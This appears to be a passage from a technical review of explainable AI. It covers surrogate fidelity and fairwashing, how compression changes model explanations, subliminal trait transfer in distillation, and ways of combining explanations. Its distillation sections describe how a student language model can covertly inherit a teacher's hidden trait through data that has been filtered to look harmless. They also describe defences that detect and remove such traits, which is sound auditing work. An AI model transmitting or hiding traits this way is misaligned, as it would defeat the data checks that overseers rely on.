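The language model's surrogates had an average R² of 0.976 and were off by 0.126 in log-odds on average. An analyst's surrogate, which Liu and Yang fitted for comparison, had an R² of 0.959 and was off by 0.186. The language model's surrogates were more accurate but much harder to read, because they typically used 128 terms and the analyst's used 42.

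The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, three on each of 24 flawed models. All three failures were on the same model, whose flaw was a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are), the smallest of the reversals. Because the three runs on each model either all succeeded or all failed, they count as only 24 separate tests, and the 95 per cent interval for the success rate is 80 to 99 per cent. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24, but it had a considerable advantage because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

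False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 655 failed their test, which mostly required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. A later analysis found that 412 of these were real effects too small to pass, and another 79 were true for at least 5 per cent of patients. The other 164, or 15 per cent of the checkable reports, did not appear in the model at all. The language model reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models.

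The order of the reported problems helped only when there was a planted flaw. The language model listed that flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. On models without a planted flaw, the first problem listed passed the check in 6 runs and was not in the model in 11. Someone who receives such a list therefore has to test each claim by querying the model, starting at the top.

Faithful descriptions of the models were also a poor guide to the data. Of the 601 unexpected relationships the language model listed in the clean models, only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of features.

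The planted flaws were large and contradicted medical knowledge, so an auditor could recognise them without outcome data. Hidden bias may look reasonable, as when a score adds risk for unemployment. An auditor who can query the black box then still needs an outcome model to decide whether the added risk is too high.

### What to require of a surrogate used as evidence

In the stroke study, the analyst's surrogate had no terms for most of the feature combinations that defined the underestimated subgroups. Its R² was still at least 0.90 for every model, so high overall fidelity could again hide errors in a small group.

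Such errors sometimes make the black box look fairer than it is. *Fairwashing* (2019) applies the term to a surrogate that has high fidelity but is much less unfair than the model it explains. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such surrogates can keep their high fidelity on people whose data were not used to build them, and even when the owner replaces the black box with another model. High fidelity on new cases therefore does not prove that a surrogate reflects the black box's bias accurately.

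A surrogate can have 95 per cent fidelity and still conceal a large gap between two groups' refusal rates. Suppose a bank refuses 150 of 500 applicants in group A and 100 of 500 in group B.

| | Refused in group A | Refused in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Surrogate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Fidelity of the surrogate | 90% | 100% | |

The surrogate matches 950 of the 1,000 decisions but shows no gap. Even its fidelity of 90 per cent in group A may not alarm anyone. The direction of the errors reveals the problem, since all 50 mismatches are refusals that the surrogate presents as acceptances. An auditor should therefore ask for fidelity in each subgroup and for separate counts of mismatches in each direction.

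The auditor should also choose the cases. An owner who selects them may leave out the people the black box treats worst, and no test on the selected cases would reveal the omission. A random sample from the complete record of past decisions is safer. With this sample, the auditor can calculate the gap between groups directly from the black box's decisions, then use surrogates to investigate the cause.

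Finally, the auditor should fit more than one surrogate. Aïvodji and colleagues recommend calculating the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If all of them show a gap close to the black box's own, it would be hard to produce a misleading surrogate without losing fidelity. If the gaps range from 0 to 10 points, the owner could have picked the surrogate that looked fairest, and the auditor should not accept any single one as evidence that the black box is fair.

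## Checking what compression has changed

Users often receive a compressed version of a model, while the analyst may have studied the original. Pruning, quantisation and distillation all produce a different function, so explanations of the original may not hold for the compressed model. Developers commonly accept a compressed model because its accuracy has hardly fallen, but accuracy does not measure how many individual predictions have changed, or whether the model makes the unchanged ones for the same reasons.

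### Why equal accuracy is a weak check

Suppose a model and its compressed version each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases. They agree on every case if they make the same 100 errors, but disagree on 200 cases if they have no errors in common, because one is right whenever the other is wrong. In general, two yes-or-no classifiers with the same accuracy a, where a is at least one half, can disagree on a fraction of up to 2(1 − a) of the cases.

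Let "lost" be the number of cases that only the original gets right, and "gained" the number that only the compressed version gets right. Then, for n cases,

change in accuracy = (gained − lost)/n

changed predictions = (gained + lost)/n

The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of cases gained and the number lost. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for two classifiers on the same cases, also tests for that difference. Its statistic, (gained − lost)²/(gained + lost), must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5 per cent level. With 60 cases lost and 55 gained, it is 25/115, or 0.22, so the difference is not significant even though 115 people get a different answer.

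Those 115 changes may also fall mostly on one group.

| Group | Cases | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a rare condition | 50 | 40 | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 860 | 30 | 53 | 883 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 60 | 55 | 895 |

Overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. For patients with the rare condition it falls from 80 to 24 per cent.

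### How to carry out the check

The analyst runs the original and compressed models on the same cases and counts the predictions that changed. This doesn't require real outcomes, so it works on any recent batch of cases. Comparing the models' scores also shows which predictions came close to changing. The analyst then breaks the changes down by subgroup and, where outcomes are available, separates predictions that became wrong from those that became right.

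The analyst then compares explanations on the cases where the prediction stayed the same, using the agreement measures described earlier and the same baselines for chance and for noise in the explanation method.

Finally, the analyst tests how faithful both sets of explanations are. For each model, the analyst removes the inputs that its own explanation ranks highest, for example by blacking out part of a photograph, and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A fragile model may lose confidence whatever is missing, so the analyst compares this fall with the fall after removing the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

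| Explanations before and after | Faithfulness after compression | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | High | The compressed model still relies on much the same inputs |
| Different | High | The compressed model may have come to rely on other inputs |
| Similar | Low | The explanations were probably poor before compression too, which the original's own score can confirm |
| Different | Low | The explanation method may no longer work on this model, so the difference is hard to interpret |

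When the two models' explanations differ and both are faithful, the analyst can also test the original model's explanation on the compressed model by removing the inputs that explanation identifies. If this lowers the compressed model's confidence as much as removing the inputs identified by its own explanation, both sets of inputs matter to the compressed model, and its reasons may have changed less than the two explanations suggest.

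### Rare cases lose most

Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 and 2020 that pruning image networks could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while making the networks worse mainly on rare and atypical examples. In 2023 Holste and colleagues found the same pattern in medical images, where performance fell more for rare diseases than for common ones, but they tested only one pruning method.

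Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested four in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They used chest X-rays with 20 labels and photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion. In the X-rays, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. They pruned two types of network by up to 95 per cent, in steps of five percentage points, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

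Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. SNIP removes the weights whose removal should change the model's error least. It estimates this change by multiplying each weight by the slope of the error with respect to that weight. GraSP is designed to keep the weights that the network needs to continue learning. Random pruning served as the baseline.

With all four methods, rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their average precision at lower levels of pruning than common classes did, and they tended to lose more at 95 per cent pruning. Average precision measures how well a model ranks images with a condition above images without it. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns common diseases through several overlapping routes and rare ones through only a few, so pruning is more likely to remove something the network needs to recognise a rare disease, but they did not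 test this directly. Figures for the rarest classes are noisy, since one had only 55 test images, but the pattern held in both data sets and both types of network.

### How far the explanations move

Explanations changed in a different pattern. Khalid and colleagues made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that raise the score for a class, and compared the top 20 per cent of pixels before and after pruning. How much the heatmaps changed depended on the pruning method, with no consistent difference between rare and common classes. With magnitude pruning, they stayed almost identical at low pruning levels, then the match suddenly collapsed. SNIP changed them gradually. GraSP changed them immediately and then left them fairly stable, while random pruning quickly destroyed the match.

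The SNIP and GraSP networks were trained on the medical images after pruning, but the magnitude-pruned and randomly pruned networks were not. Some of SNIP's advantage may therefore come from the training rather than the pruning method.

The collapse may also come partly from Grad-CAM itself, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps. After 95 per cent magnitude pruning, at least 99 per cent of those gradients were close to zero, compared with 28 to 66 per cent in the unpruned networks. This leaves almost no gradient signal for weighting the maps. A strange heatmap from such a heavily pruned network may therefore reflect the failure of Grad-CAM as much as a new reason for the prediction. The network was also predicting badly by that point.

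Quantisation can change explanations at much milder settings. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, trained five image networks to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, then stored the weights in 8 or 4 bits without retraining. Accuracy fell only slightly. The table shows the average correlation between each quantised network's heatmaps and those of its original, for Grad-CAM and LIME.

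| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

DenseNet161 barely changed. For EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, the top 20 per cent of pixels under LIME had an overlap of 0.14 with the original's, where overlap is the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either set. Two unrelated heatmaps would share 4 per cent of the image and together cover 36 per cent, an overlap of 0.11, so 0.14 is hardly better than chance. In one photograph of a bicycle, the network's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54, but its answer stayed the same.

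Rabbi and colleagues attribute the differences to how the networks connect their layers. But the two least stable networks are also the two smallest, and a small network may have less redundancy to absorb rounding errors. Rabbi and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which Kerkouri and colleagues also found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive, so the finding about that network is probably sound whatever the cause. LIME's random sampling may also explain part of its lower figures.

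They also looked at images that only the original network classified correctly. For these images, the average Grad-CAM correlations were negative, from −0.05 down to −0.63, and they conclude that the quantised networks had come to rely on different parts of the image. That may be true, but if each heatmap explains its own network's answer, the two heatmaps explain different classes, so one would expect them to be opposite.

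### Whether the explanations are still faithful

An explanation can change after compression and still be faithful to the compressed model. Rabbi and colleagues measured faithfulness with two tests. In the first, they blacked out the highest-ranked regions of an image step by step. In the second, they started from a blurred image and restored the same regions. If an explanation is faithful, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first test and recovers quickly in the second, so they used the gap between the average confidence in the two tests as a score. With Grad-CAM, the score for DenseNet161 was 0.368 before quantisation and 0.364 at 4 bits.

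They conclude that explanations remain faithful after quantisation, but their LIME results are mixed. The score fell from 0.43 to 0.34 for VGG19 and rose from 0.06 to 0.13 for MobileNetV2. The 0.06 score means that LIME barely identified the regions important to MobileNetV2 even before compression, so the model's low LIME correlation in the table partly reflects a comparison between two poor explanations.

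Results were worse for language models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. They used eight data sets and five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers, starting with those that changed their input least. Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points.

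To test LIME and KernelSHAP explanations, they measured

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the top-ranked words

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence with only the top-ranked words

and averaged each over the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of words. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model needs the words it names, and low sufficiency, because those words are nearly enough alone.

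Comprehensiveness tended to fall as more layers were removed. For Mistral 7B on a set of yes-or-no questions, removing 12 layers lowered accuracy from 84 to 77 per cent and comprehensiveness from 0.34 to 0.20. Sometimes faithfulness changed when accuracy did not. Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B left its accuracy on the same questions at 82 per cent, but comprehensiveness dropped from 0.38 to 0.09. Removing three more layers brought it back up to 0.34. Because this reversal is so sharp, the experiment should be rerun before anyone tries to explain the result.

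Stable accuracy can also mean that a model was already failing. On one set of film reviews, Llama-2 scored 49.4 per cent before pruning and 49.1 per cent at every reported level afterwards, while comprehensiveness varied between −0.01 and 0.25. Llama-3 also ended at 49.1 per cent, and the smaller Qwen model at 50.9. Since 49.1 and 50.9 add up to 100, the two Llama models were probably labelling every review positive and Qwen every review negative, or the reverse, which left little to explain.

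Sufficiency also tended to fall, though less consistently. A lower sufficiency score would by itself count as an improvement, but Tropeano and colleagues point out that a drop in overall confidence lowers both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For example, removing the top words might lower the original model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 and the pruned model's from 0.6 to 0.2. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.6 for the original and 0.4 for the pruned model, so faithfulness would seem to have fallen by a third. Khalid and colleagues instead divided the fall in confidence by the starting confidence, which gives both models the same score, 0.67.

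People looking at a pruned model's explanations might not notice a problem with their faithfulness. Four annotators marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts. Their agreement with the models' top-ranked words stayed fairly stable under pruning, even where faithfulness varied greatly.

### When pruning seems to help

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about networks that recognise American and German traffic signs. They pruned 10 to 20 per cent of the weights, before or after training, and made heatmaps with three gradient methods. The pruned networks' heatmaps looked cleaner and followed the outlines of the figures on the signs.

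Suwal and colleagues used two measurements to try to confirm this impression. One was sparsity, or how far an explanation concentrates on a few pixels. Pruning after training changed sparsity by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the American signs, pruning before training made the explanations less sparse, by up to 0.25. The researchers argue that the measure doesn't capture a visible improvement, but they chose it to test the claim that pruning makes explanations sparser, and the results don't support that claim.

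The other measurement, faithfulness, tracked accuracy as the highest-ranked pixels were removed in steps and replaced with estimated values. With simple gradient heatmaps on the American signs, nearly all the pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the original, which suggests that the heatmaps identified pixels that mattered. It could also mean that pruned networks lose more accuracy when any pixels are missing. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would distinguish these explanations.

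Pruning also lowered accuracy on the American signs, from 97.6 per cent for the original network to about 95 per cent for networks pruned after training and then fine-tuned.

A model's explanations can change even when its predictions don't. Suwal and colleagues describe an experiment in which another group removed the least important neurons from a trained network without affecting its predictions, but some of the explanations collapsed.

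### When a model explains itself

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and quantisation may alter these explanations. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantised to 8 or 4 bits using three common techniques. They asked each model either to reason in words or to produce a counterfactual, a lightly edited version of the input that would change its answer.

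On average, compression made explanations modestly worse. Explanation quality fell by up to 4.4 per cent on automatic measures, and faithfulness fell by 3.9 per cent for explanations in words and 1.5 per cent for counterfactuals. In a study with 48 people, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5 per cent. Language models used as judges agreed fairly well with one another but not with the people, so they could not replace human raters here. High ratings do not show that an explanation is faithful, since a convincing explanation can be false.

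Some large changes do not show up in the averages. Wang and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness for explanations in words. The hint test adds a hint favouring one answer to the prompt, and an explanation counts as unfaithful if it does not reflect the hint's influence. The other test, CC-SHAP, measures how far the inputs that drove the answer also drove the explanation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

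| Model and 4-bit technique | Data | Hint test, before and after | CC-SHAP, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, GPTQ | Sentence pairs | 90% → 42% | 0.82 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, GPTQ | Health claims | 94% → 49% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| Llama3 70B, bitsandbytes | Sentence pairs | 87% → 83% | 0.74 → 0.28 |

The hint test suggests a severe drop in faithfulness for the Qwen model, while CC-SHAP suggests a slight improvement. For the Llama model, the hint test shows little change but CC-SHAP shows a steep fall. Someone who ran only one test could have approved either model, depending on the test. The Llama result also weakens the paper's general finding that larger models keep their faithfulness better.

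The net change in faithfulness, like the net change in accuracy, hides changes in both directions. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was quantised to 4 bits, some explanations became unfaithful and a smaller number became faithful.

### Why the experiments conflict

| Study | Models | Compression | Training after compression | How it tested faithfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalid and colleagues | Two image networks | 5 to 95% of weights pruned | With SNIP and GraSP only | Fall in confidence, relative to its starting level | Stable with SNIP and GraSP, collapse with magnitude pruning at high levels |
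| Rabbi and colleagues | Five image networks | 8 or 4 bits | None | Confidence as regions disappear and return | Stable with Grad-CAM, mixed with LIME |
| Tropeano and colleagues | Five language models | 1 to 16 attention layers removed | None | Absolute fall in confidence | Often worse, and erratic |
| Wang and colleagues | Six language models | 8 or 4 bits | None | Hint test, CC-SHAP and a check of counterfactuals | Small average fall, large in some settings |
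| Suwal and colleagues | Two image networks | 10 to 20% of weights pruned | In some versions | Fall in accuracy | Better |

Differences in the level of compression explain much of the conflict. Suwal and colleagues stopped pruning at 20 per cent, a level at which magnitude pruning had hardly changed the heatmaps of the medical networks either. The collapse came only at much higher levels. It is still disputed whether light pruning improves explanations or leaves them unchanged, and the evidence for improvement rests on the explanations' appearance and on a test without a random-pixel control.

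The unit of compression matters too, because removing an attention layer deletes a whole step of the calculation, whereas rounding a weight from 32 bits to 8 changes that weight only slightly. The two groups that studied language models also tested different kinds of explanation. Tropeano and colleagues explained the models from outside with LIME and KernelSHAP, while Wang and colleagues asked the models for their own explanations.

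Differences between architectures are at least as large as differences between compression methods. EfficientNet-B0 lost far more of its original explanations at 8 bits than DenseNet161 did at 4 bits. The results in the table therefore cannot replace testing the exact model and setting an organisation plans to use. The report should either divide changes in overall confidence out of the faithfulness measure or give them alongside it.

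### Students that match outputs by other means

Pruning and quantisation start from the original model's weights, so they usually preserve much of its internal structure. A distilled student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it can match the teacher on every recorded case and still work differently inside, just as f = x₁ and g = x₂ give the same outputs on data where x₁ always equals x₂.

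Researchers can look for differences between the teacher and the student with a crosscoder, a small extra network that learns one list of features from which it can rebuild the internal activity of both models. Each feature has a separate strength in each model, and a feature with zero strength in one appears to belong only to the other. Training normally penalises total strength to keep the features few and readable, but this penalty can make a feature that both models share appear to belong to only one.

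Suppose a feature really has strength 10 in the teacher and 1 in the student, and the crosscoder chooses the strengths t and s that minimise

(10 − t)² + (1 − s)² + 2(t + s)

The solution is t = 9 and s = 0, so the feature seems to be missing from the student, although the student has a weak version of it. The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder stores a common feature once or as two features, one for each model, so a shared feature can appear as a pair of exclusive ones. Before reporting that a student lacks a feature, the analyst should switch off the corresponding activity in the student and check whether its outputs change.

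### Subliminal learning

A student can also learn preferences from its teacher that the training data don't seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference, then trained a second copy of the same base model on the numbers. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning and also observed it when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model.

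A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this is possible. Its task output is a + b, and its trait output is a. The teacher acquires the trait when a rises from 0 to 1, which also raises its task output to 1. Each student then learns to match the teacher's task output without training on its trait output.

| Model | Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights (a, b) | Task output | Trait output |
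|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Student with the same start | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | 1 | ½ |
| Student with a different start | (0, 2) | (−½, 1½) | 1 | −½ |

Gradient descent changes a and b equally, because they affect the task output equally. Training the student with the same start raises its task output by 1, so each weight rises by ½ and the student acquires half the trait. Training the student with the different start lowers its task output and moves it away from the trait.

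Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for the general case. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that shows how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. If the student minimises squared error, its first small step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

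Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher at this step, whatever the training inputs are about, and it moves towards the teacher unless the trait left the outputs on those inputs completely unchanged. The proof needs a student that starts at or very near the teacher's own starting point. It covers a single small step, and real training takes many.

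Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined what happens over a full training run. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that had no meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, on average over 100 seeds, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

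The student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition at 78 per cent of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent. In the two-weight example, this removal would mean changing only b. Students trained with and without the removal matched the teacher's three outputs about equally closely, so fidelity on the training task did not reveal that one of them could read digits. A milder remedy keeps the student close to its starting outputs early in training, but it lowered accuracy only to 49 per cent. Complete removal works better but requires labelled examples of the trait, so the developer must already know what to look for.

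### How a trait travels between language models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the transfer in two open language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction. Adding that direction to the activity, as a steering vector, has much the same effect as the instruction. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activity shifted in a similar direction.

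Removing the direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers left students with almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of the trait. Of 16 animal preferences tested in one model, the four that a steering vector could not induce also failed to transfer, so the strength of the vector gives some indication of which traits will transfer.

This would explain why the base model matters. The direction affects which numbers the teacher generates, but how it does so depends on that model's weights. In another model, the corresponding direction doesn't make the same numbers easier to predict, so training doesn't favor adding it.

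It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Blank and colleagues found that traits transferred only under low-rank training, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and not with plain gradient descent. In the title of another 2026 paper, Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of low-rank training. But all of the digit network's weights were trained, so low-rank training cannot be necessary in every setting.

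### What inspecting the training data can miss

Many checks on a distilled model consist of reading or filtering the data it learned from. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, had a teacher model that preferred a particular animal write number sequences, lists of names and minerals, news summaries and other material. They removed references to the animal with keyword rules and then with a language model. Student models still picked up preferences from every type of data, although not for every animal. From the news summaries, the preference for whales transferred nearly every time, but the one for giraffes never did.

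If a filter finds nothing, that therefore shows only that the data don't mention the trait. The data may still carry it through small regularities in the teacher's output. Methods that examine data through a model's internal activity may detect some of these regularities, but a human reader can't see them.

A developer who knows which trait to fear can test the student for it directly. For unknown traits, Egan and colleagues compare weights. They train copies of the same base model on several data sets from one teacher and record how each copy's weights change. Useful skills should appear to different degrees in different copies, because the tasks differ, whereas a trait that colours everything the teacher writes should appear to much the same degree in all of them. Their method looks for the consistent part by calculating

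û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in weights and S measures how much the changes vary between copies. If the directions vary independently, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance.

Suppose four copies move by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 4, so the plain average points mostly along the skill's direction. The variances are 0.01 and 4. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait's direction.

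In the tests that Egan and colleagues highlight, removing this direction from a student eliminated its preference for owls or butterflies and left its performance on the task intact. Pushing the weights far along the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so reading the answers can reveal an unknown trait. The experiments used only one base model with low-rank training, and every trait was an animal preference that came from an instruction. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone still has to find out what the direction does.

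All this requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have. The auditor can at least ask which model produced the training data and which base model the student started from. If the teacher and student share a base model, the auditor should test the student for the teacher's known faults, even if the data look harmless. Starting from an unrelated base model greatly reduces the risk that the student inherits these faults, but developers often start a student from its teacher's weights because distillation then works better.

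## Combining explanations or reporting the conflict, and what it costs

Some disagreement usually remains after the analyst has matched the settings, measured the noise and looked for a cause. Someone then has to decide what to tell the reader.

| Option | When it is right | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average the explanations | The reader wants to know about the data, and the models differ mainly by small random errors | Opposite effects that cancel out |
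| Deploy the ensemble and explain it | The organisation can afford to run several models for every prediction | Faults that all the members share |
| Report only what all good models agree on | A false statement would do more harm than a missing one | The disputed features, which may be the ones that matter |
| Report a range | The reader can make use of uncertainty, as a researcher can | Whether two features rise and fall together |
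| Withhold the explanation | Nobody is owed reasons, or a person can take over the decision | Which people get no answer |

### Averaging the explanations

Averaging works well when each model's explanation is the truth plus a small error of its own. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four independent features, then trained five kinds of model on them. The table gives each feature's mean absolute SHAP value.

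| Model | Credit inquiries | Length of history | Share of credit used | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Plain neural network | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |
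| Average of the five | 37.5 | 30.9 | 23.4 | 23.2 |

The average is within 2 points of the truth for every feature, while the worst single value is off by more than 4. But all five models underestimate the share of credit used, so the average does too. The average also puts the last two features in the right order only by luck, because they differ by 0.1 and the standard error of that difference is about 0.8.

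Averaging fails badly when the models disagree about a feature's direction.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +6 | +6 | −12 | 0 |
| Debt | +3 | +4 | +5 | +4 |

Every model ranks income first, yet income's average attribution is zero. Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their own method: attributions of v, v and −2v average to zero, although each is at least v in size. Reporting the standard deviation (here 8.5 points for income) next to the average would at least warn the reader that the models disagree.

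The SHAP value of zero for income is correct for this applicant if the bank deploys an ensemble that averages the three outputs, because averaging the outputs also averages their SHAP values, but it is wrong if the bank deploys model A.

Vascotto and colleagues scaled the explanations from their three types of model to the same length, then averaged them. They hoped the average would be more trustworthy than the individual explanations, and tested how similar it stayed when they altered a case slightly. The scores below are average rank correlations, in per cent.

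| Data set | Nearest neighbour | Random forest | Neural network | Average explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 61 | 89 | 85 | 75 |
| Bank marketing | 52 | 74 | 79 | 66 |
| Home equity loans | 71 | 81 | 84 | 78 |
| Breast cancer | 83 | 81 | 98 | 85 |
| White wine | 70 | 67 | 93 | 67 |

The averaged explanation was about as robust as its three parts, but never as robust as the neural network's explanation. On all five data sets, it scored below the mean of the three parts. Averaging therefore has to be justified by the value of combining different kinds of model, which this test doesn't measure.

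Vascotto and colleagues also tested whether a robust average indicates that the three models agree on the prediction. They measured how often a case on which the models agreed had a higher robustness score than one on which they disagreed, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The result was 50 to 61 per cent on four data sets. It was 92 per cent on the breast cancer data, but the models disagreed on only four test cases there.

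### Deploying the ensemble

An organisation that deploys the whole ensemble avoids the problem of an averaged explanation that doesn't describe any model in use. It still has to ask whether another ensemble trained the same way would give the same explanations.

Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 neural networks on each of five financial data sets, varying only the starting weights. They drew 50 separate groups of networks, turned each group into an ensemble, and compared explanations between all 1,225 pairs of ensembles. Besides plain averaging, they tried two ways to get more variety from the same number of trained networks.

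One is to add random noise to the weights of a network's first layer, make many such copies and average their outputs. The other uses the fact that two trained networks can often be joined by a path of weights along which the loss hardly changes. If ω₁ and ω₂ are the weights of the two networks, the path is

φ(t) = (1 − t)²ω₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ω₂

where t runs from 0 to 1 and training chooses the bend θ to keep the loss low. Every point on the path is a usable network, so the analyst can sample points and average their outputs. The combined method samples networks along the paths and then adds noise to each.

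For the home equity data (HELOC), the table shows how often two models gave an applicant the same top five features with the same signs. Each ensemble started from four trained networks.

| Model | SmoothGrad | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6% | 18% |
| Plain average | 25% | 39% |
| Noisy copies | 43% | 44% |
| Points along paths | 39% | 51% |
| Combined method | 55% | 55% |

Results varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 25 points or more for the combined method. With simple gradients as explanations, Ley and colleagues needed 12 networks to reach about 40 per cent agreement by plain averaging, but only 2 with the combined method. The advantage depends on the data. On German Credit, with SHAP, both methods reached 27 per cent.

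Explanations from larger ensembles agree more with each other. On the Give Me Some Credit data, with simple gradients, using a plain average of 20 networks instead of one network raised the median applicant's chance of keeping the same top five features, with the same signs, from 50 to 95 per cent. But all of these networks were trained on the same cases, so the 95 per cent is little evidence of how stable the explanations would be after retraining on new applicants.

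Methods that increase agreement can also reduce accuracy. Adding more noise to the weights sometimes kept making the explanations more alike while test accuracy fell, so Ley and colleagues allowed accuracy to drop by no more than one point. Without such a limit, an analyst could get near-perfect agreement from an ensemble too inaccurate to be useful.

### Reporting only what all good models agree on

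A ranking from first to last orders every pair of features, including pairs that the models order differently. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep only the orderings that hold in every good model, which gives a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked.

Suppose three equally good models refuse the same applicant and give these SHAP values, in points of risk.

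| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +12 | +9 | +10 | +10.3 |
| Debt | +8 | +11 | +7 | +8.7 |
| Missed payments | +5 | +4 | +6 | +5.0 |
| Time in job | −3 | −2 | −4 | −3.0 |
| Time at address | +1 | −1 | +2 | +0.7 |

The analyst starts by checking that all three models put the applicant on the same side of the average risk. They do, since the values in each column add up to more than 20 points. Time at address drops out next, because the models disagree about its sign. The analyst then compares the sizes of the remaining features, pair by pair. Income and debt each outweigh missed payments in all three models, and missed payments outweigh time in job. Models A and C put income above debt, but model B does the reverse, so that pair stays unranked:

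income, debt (unranked) → missed payments → time in job

The average would have put income above debt and hidden model B's disagreement. Laberge and colleagues show that a model that disagrees with the average can be one of the better ones. They trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, had the same role. Four of the networks ranked x₂ above x₁, as did the average. The fifth ranked x₁ first, and it had the second-lowest error of the five. A standard score for agreement between rankings was 0.87 out of 1 for both features, which suggests a reliable ranking even though the two are equally important. The partial order left them unranked.

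Laberge and colleagues prove that when all good models agree on the signs of two features and rank one above the other, the average of any group of those models ranks them the same way. The partial order, which keeps only the rankings shared by all good models, therefore never contradicts the average, but it ranks fewer pairs of features.

Three models, or even a hundred, cannot establish what all good models agree on. For some model classes, Laberge and colleagues can check the whole Rashomon set without listing it. To test whether income always outweighs debt, they find the good model that comes closest to reversing the two. For additive models with squared error, the extreme values come from a formula:

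value in the best model ± c√(ε − L)

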